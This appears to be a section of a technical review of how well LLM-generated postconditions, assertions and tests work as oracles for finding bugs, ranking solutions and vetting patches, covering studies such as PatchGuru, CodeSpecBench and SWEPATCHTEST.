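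Le-Anh and colleagues also trained the model on faulty programs paired with assertions that described the intended behaviour. This seems especially relevant to bug reports, because it could teach the model not to copy a fault from the code in its prompt. The scores in the table don't test this, since the models were annotating correct solutions. In a separate experiment, models judged whether programs written for contest problems were correct. Each problem came with a full description of what the program should do, and some of the programs contained real human mistakes. SpecCoder raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score modestly, from 0.28 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

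## How well the conditions serve as test oracles

A developer might use generated conditions to look for bugs in existing code, choose among candidate programs, or decide whether to merge a patch. An error rate that is tolerable for one of these tasks can make the conditions useless for another.

### Catching known bugs in Java

In the first large test of bug-finding, Endres and colleagues used 525 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, excluding those they could not reproduce under Java 8. GPT-4 and StarChat each generated ten postconditions, each covering a single aspect of behavior, for every function that a repair had changed. They did this once from comments and some surrounding code, and again with the buggy function added. The prompts never included the bug reports. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the buggy version.

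Together, the 33,600 postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12%. One of the 64 was in Apache Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. A function there wraps long text, and its comment explains that `width` is the number of characters to display per line. A mistake in the indentation made every line after the first too long. GPT-4 turned the comment into a check without seeing the function's code:

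```java
assert result.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

Each bug had at least 40 postconditions, and the only way to tell which were right was to run them on the repaired code. When the prompt included the buggy function, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled, but only 39% held on the repaired code. Nearly half of those that compiled would therefore have raised a false alarm on correct code.

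Endres and colleagues also compared their results with TOGA, a neural tool that adds assertions and expected exceptions to automatically generated tests. Of the 101 bugs caught by either method, the postconditions alone caught 59, TOGA alone caught 37, and both caught 5. For most of the bugs that TOGA missed, no generated test reached the faulty code. The postconditions ran under Defects4J's own trigger tests, which reach that code by design, so much of their advantage came from better inputs. TOGA mostly caught bugs involving exceptions, which these postconditions did not cover.

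Daikon did far worse on the same 101 bugs. It produced postconditions for 78 of them, but only three postconditions distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one, and two of those were wrong.

### PatchGuru

A condition can expose a bug only if some call triggers the bug. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write the inputs as well as the checks. The tool examines pull requests, so it relies mainly on the developer's description of a change, plus any issue linked in that description. A developer who has written the fix usually knows more about the intended behaviour than someone reporting a bug.

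PatchGuru puts the old and new versions of a function into one small program and compares them. For a pull request that makes `remove_duplicates` drop repeated numbers altogether, such a program could look like this:

```python
def old(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def new(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]

# Behaviour that should stay the same
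assert new([1, 3, 4]) == old([1, 3, 4])

# Behaviour that should change
assert old([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]
assert new([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

A third kind of assertion covers behaviour that did not exist before the change.

One of the real cases comes from Marshmallow, a Python library for converting and validating data. According to its title, the pull request adds support for file URLs to the URL validator, but the description contains little more than a remark about optional hostnames and a link to an issue. The issue describes how the validator rejects addresses such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`, which have no hostname. PatchGuru follows the link, uses a model to extract the parts of the discussion about the change, and then collects the changed function, its class and the functions it calls.

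The model uses this material to write the assertions, the inputs and a comparison program with placeholders. PatchGuru then fills the placeholders with the real old and new code. For Marshmallow, the first version checked that the old and new functions both accept an ordinary web address and reject an invalid one, and that only the new function accepts a file URL without a hostname. All these assertions passed.

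When everything passes, PatchGuru asks the model to generalise the assertions and try edge cases. The model added `FILE:///etc/passwd`. URL schemes are case-insensitive, so the new function should have accepted it too, but it raised an error.

When an assertion about the new code fails, PatchGuru runs a self-review. The model receives the description, the code change and the error, and judges whether the code or the assertion is wrong. Here it judged the code wrong, and PatchGuru issued a warning. If it judges the assertion wrong, it proposes a correction and the process continues. When an assertion about the old code fails, PatchGuru assumes that the old code is right and that the model misinterpreted it, so it has the model repair the assertion. The model also repairs missing names and other execution errors.

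### Results on 400 pull requests

Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru with GPT-5-mini on 400 recent pull requests that each changed one function. They took 100 each from Marshmallow, the machine-learning library Keras, the data-analysis library pandas and the scientific library SciPy. PatchGuru produced working checks for 336 of the pull requests and issued 39 warnings, of which 24 were real, a precision of 0.62.

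The code was wrong in 17 of the real cases. In the other seven, the code worked properly but the description of the change was inaccurate. For a team that cares only about faulty code, the precision is therefore 17 out of 39, or 44%. Developers had already merged all 400 changes, so their reviews and tests had missed these bugs. Twelve of the bugs were still in the latest versions, and the projects' maintainers confirmed all twelve and fixed eleven.

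Some of the bugs were incomplete changes. In one pandas case, removing the first and last characters of the new output should have given the old output, but the patch achieved this for one type of text category and not another. Other bugs were regressions. For example, after one Keras repair, a function no longer rejected data of the wrong length.

Nobody knows how many bugs the 400 changes contained in total, so these results do not show what share PatchGuru finds. The following comparison on the same changes is more informative:

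| Method | Warnings | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
| PatchGuru without the edge-case step | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
| PatchGuru without self-review | 195 | about 25 | about 0.13 |
| Testora | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |

Testora, an earlier tool, runs generated tests on both versions of the code and asks a model whether any difference in their results was intended. It can't find a bug like Marshmallow's, where both versions wrongly reject the address in capitals, but it found five bugs that PatchGuru missed.

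Self-review makes the biggest difference to precision. The precision figures without it are rough because Le-Cong and colleagues checked only 20 of the discarded warnings. One of the 20 pointed to a real bug, so self-review may have discarded more bugs than the table shows.

OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that reviews changes by reading them, found 12 of PatchGuru's 24 real cases. On 40 other randomly chosen changes, it gave 23 warnings, two of them real. Both tools used GPT-5-mini, so PatchGuru's advantage in precision does not come from a better model.

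Le-Cong and colleagues also measured the strength of PatchGuru's checks with mutants of the new code. The checks caught 70% of the mutants, the developers' own tests caught 58%, and the two together caught 81%. For SciPy, the researchers could run the developers' tests for only the 29 most recent changes.

On average, an analysis took 8.9 minutes and cost about $0.07, which comes to a little over a dollar per real warning. The dollar figures exclude the time people spend reading warnings, which is probably the larger expense.

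### Checking chosen inputs instead of every call

Strong checks are much easier to write in PatchGuru because an assertion has to hold only for the inputs given with it, while a general postcondition has to hold on every call that the tests make. The general postcondition for `remove_duplicates` in the first section did not constrain order, but an assertion that the answer for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` is `[1, 3, 4]` fixes the order without a rule for every list. The function also needs no separate precondition if every chosen input is legal.

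The old version's output also serves as the expected answer wherever behaviour should stay the same. A postcondition attached to a single version would have to recompute that answer or check a weaker property. But if the old code has another bug that the description doesn't mention, the comparison will require the new version to keep it.

Letting the model choose the inputs also has drawbacks. Faults that appear only on other inputs go unnoticed, and the model may choose inputs that could never occur. Unrealistic inputs caused eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms. Some were objects that the model had invented so that the function could run by itself, and others broke a rule that the function's callers always follow. A wrapper running under the project's tests normally receives realistic calls. An accurate precondition could have filtered out some of PatchGuru's bad inputs, so the two approaches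 could work well together.

Three of the remaining seven false alarms came from wrong assertions, two from overlooked differences between environments, and two from cases the researchers could not settle. So wrong assertions were a much smaller problem than in CodeSpecBench, although self-review had already removed many of them.

### Ranking candidate solutions

Chen and colleagues combined model-written inputs with general conditions to choose among solutions to the puzzles in CodeSpecBench. For each puzzle, a model wrote ten solutions, a specification and five test inputs. The researchers discarded inputs that the precondition rejected, ran every solution on the rest, and ranked the solutions by how often their outputs satisfied the postcondition.

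| Model | Random solution is right | Top-ranked solution is right | At least one of five random solutions is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 73.9% | 84.1% |

The gains are small. A method that always picked a correct solution when the ten included one would score at least as high as the last column, so the specifications produced at most about a fifth of the possible improvement.

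It is more surprising that the specifications helped at all, since in the main evaluation Qwen3-8B's passed the strict test on only 6.0% of the puzzles and Qwen3-32B's on 18.0%. Ranking tolerates some errors because a false alarm that affects every solution equally leaves their order unchanged. For example, the postcondition for internet addresses that required the result to contain no full stop rejects every solution, correct or incorrect, so all ten tie and the choice is no worse than random. An overly strict precondition may waste a few test inputs but doesn't count against any solution.

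Chen and colleagues tried this ranking only on self-contained puzzles, not on the repository issues. Ranking patches for a real project would also require working wrappers and realistic inputs.

### Accepting or rejecting a patch

Suppose a team instead uses each specification as a veto, merging a patch only if the conditions accept it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores on the repository issues give an idea of how this would go. The model's patches were right for 45.8% of the issues. Its specifications accepted the repaired code for 37.4% of the issues and failed to reject the buggy code for 42.8%. If a right patch behaves like the developers' repair and a wrong one like the unpatched code, then:

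```
right and accepted:     0.458 × 0.374 = 0.171
wrong and accepted:     0.542 × 0.428 = 0.232
right among accepted:   0.171 / (0.171 + 0.232) = 42%
```

Before the veto, 45.8% of the patches were correct, so the accepted patches are correct slightly less often than a random selection would be. Among the rejected patches, 48% would be correct. A specification's acceptance would therefore give the team no evidence that a patch is correct.

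Passing the generated conditions is evidence that a patch is right only if right patches pass more often than wrong ones. In CodeSpecBench's terms, correctness and completeness must add up to more than 100%. The totals are 94.6% for Claude, 83.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77.4% for GPT-5.

The calculation assumes that whether a patch is correct is independent of the specification's quality. An issue that is easy to repair may also be easy to specify, which would help the veto, but the published totals limit how much. Claude's patches were correct for 229 issues, and its specifications accepted the repair for 187. In the most favourable case, all 187 are among the 229. Between 59% and 68% of the accepted patches would then be correct, which is a real improvement, but about a third or more would still be wrong.

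Assuming that wrong patches behave like unpatched code probably makes the veto look better than it is. Many wrong patches fix the reported example but fail elsewhere, and a condition written around that example will accept them. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 212 tasks in which the developers' original change had introduced a defect that a later change repaired. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The tasks are deliberately unfavourable, so the rate should be better in ordinary work.

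In one example from pytest, a contributor changed how the tool recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copy of Python packages, so that it looked for a standard marker file. Environments made with the package manager conda did not have this file, so pytest began to collect tests from the packages installed in them. A postcondition that faithfully expressed the new rule would have accepted the faulty change.

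The calculation also assumes that the team does no screening, so it understates how well the veto could perform. Suppose that none of Claude's 90 specifications whose wrappers never ran accepted the repair or rejected the bug. Discarding them would then raise the share of right patches among those accepted to about 56%, but the veto would still block more than half of the right patches.

Screening out conditions that accept the reported behaviour would help less than it seems, because it requires a runnable test of the reported case, and that test can already reject any patch that leaves the bug in place. Conditions are useful here only if they reject wrong patches that pass this test.

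### Tests written from issues

Tests are the most direct alternative to these conditions, since a model can write them from the same issue reports. Tools such as Otter generate tests from issues to validate patches. SWT-Bench, an earlier benchmark for such tests, counts a set of tests as successful if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference repair. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWEPATCHTEST* that this criterion is too lenient because the tests might still reject other correct repairs or accept wrong ones.

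They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 issues and used each project's official tests to label them right or wrong. An average issue has about 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones. Twelve agent configurations then wrote their own tests for each issue. The table applies the veto calculation to four of them, again supposing that 45.8% of patches are right:

| What judges the patch | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Right among accepted |
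|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 42% |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 79% |
| Tests by Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 80% |
| Tests by Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 76% |
| Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 71% |

The generated tests are clearly useful as evidence for a patch, and they were scored against real wrong patches rather than unpatched code. But the comparison does not show that tests are inherently better than conditions. Agents running 2026 models wrote the tests, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote each specification in one attempt, and the issues also differed. A fair comparison would have the same current agent write both for the same issues.

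False alarms are a serious problem for tests too. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches. The strictest standard requires tests to reproduce the bug, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met it on only 9.2% of the issues, the highest share of any configuration.

An issue from the web server Caddy shows how the mistakes arise. Caddy failed to start when the `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference repair. However, the test required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch that allowed an empty setting. It also accepted a patch that the official tests reject, because it did not check the order of the addresses. The issue mentions neither the empty setting nor the order. The first mistake is the same as the over-restrictive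 type check in Astropy. The second is debatable, since the official tests may require more than the issue does.

### Completing tests and encoding written requirements

Models can supply the final assertion of a test quite well if a person has written the rest. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues collected 13,866 assertions written by developers of 135 Java projects. They used only assertions written after August 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They removed each assertion and had ten open models write a replacement. Tests with the models' assertions caught 43% of mutants, compared with 45% for the developers' originals.

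Writing an assertion for an existing test is easier than writing a postcondition from a bug report. The developer has already chosen the input and set up the objects, and the prompt includes the code of the functions that the test calls. Before counting mutants, Molinelli and colleagues also removed any generated assertion that failed on the current code, so false alarms did not lower the score. On a project with a reported bug, this step could remove the assertion that detects the bug.

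*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* tested five models that were given only written requirements. Checks from the best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own reference checks on an average of 89% of test cases, compared with 66% for the weakest, Mistral-7B. All five models were perfect on a time-zone bug but struggled with one that involved choosing a number type by counting digits.

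Even the researchers' reference checks, based on the repairs, agreed with the actual code only 96% of the time, so a careful description can easily differ from a program in small details. The study found no clear link between a requirement's ambiguity and the accuracy of the checks, but ten bugs are too few to rule one out.

### Specifications in prose

A specification can help someone judge a patch even if it isn't executable. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested prose specifications on 174 human-reported bugs at Google. The company's repair agent attempted each bug 20 times, and only 11% of attempts succeeded. The researchers wanted to avoid wasting reviewers' time on the failures.

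Patches that break the build or existing tests are discarded first. A model then reads the bug report and the original files and writes a "fix specification", usually a diagnosis and a list of properties a correct change should have. Next, the model receives this list with the report, the patch and any test results, and judges whether the patch fixes the bug. The probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer give a rough confidence score.

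| Patches shown to reviewers | Chance that one is right |
|---|---|
| All that pass the build and regression checks | 14% |
| Those the model judges to be right | 16% |
| Top quarter by confidence | 21% |
| Top tenth by confidence | 29% |

The yes-or-no verdict is barely better than the ordinary checks. Most of the benefit comes from the confidence score, which an executable condition normally doesn't give. The stricter filters also reject many good patches. The chance that a single attempt both fixed the bug and passed the filter fell by two, four and seven percentage points respectively, which is a lot for an agent that succeeds 11% of the time.

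The written specification seems to make the judge stricter. The judge accepted 28% of bad patches with it and 64% without it. However, the judge without a specification read the agent's entire record of its work instead, and an agent's confident account of its own repair may have led the judge to accept more bad patches.

Cambronero and colleagues also had a model predict from the report alone which bugs the agent could repair. Combining this prediction with the strictest filter raised the success rate to 53%, but left patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs.

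Prose specifications added little when a test already reproduced the bug. For 50 memory errors and similar faults found by automated tools, half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were correct. The strictest filter raised that share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one. A reviewer who simply looked at four patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of seeing at least one correct patch.

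In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure et al., 2026), several of the same Google researchers had an agent describe each function's preconditions and postconditions in prose before it wrote any tests. Within five runs, its tests detected 63.2% of 90 past bugs, compared with 53.4% for an agent that wrote tests directly. The agent worked from the repaired code and was not told about the bug, so the study does not measure how well it could work out the intended behaviour from an issue report.

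When the prose conditions included the rule that the bug had broken, 54.9% of the resulting test suites caught the bug, compared with 19.4% when the conditions missed the rule. Writing the rule down may not account for the whole difference, since some rules may be easier both to notice and to test. Even with the right rule, the agent often failed because it chose inputs that were too simple or never tested the relevant case. The same weaknesses can make a good postcondition useless, because it can't catch a bug that no test triggers.

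### Uses that tolerate false alarms

A false alarm does more harm when the rejected patch is hard to replace. If a repair agent can produce another patch, wrongly discarding a good one mainly wastes computing time, which is why Cambronero and colleagues could accept a filter that removed so many correct patches. Wrongly blocking a patch that a person has spent a day writing is more serious. Claude Opus 5's tests would block one correct patch in three, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's conditions would block nearly two in three.

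Searching for bugs falls in between, because a person reads every warning. PatchGuru raised 15 false alarms over 400 pull requests, or about one for every 27. Without self-review, it would have raised one for roughly every two or three pull requests, and developers would probably have stopped reading the warnings. A team could further reduce the disruption from false alarms by having the wrapper record violations for a reviewer instead of failing the tests.

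Conditions are also useful when a developer doesn't yet know whether the code or its description is wrong. Seven of PatchGuru's warnings concerned code that worked well but did not match its pull request description. A merge gate would have blocked these changes unnecessarily, but a reviewer who saw the warning could have corrected the description.
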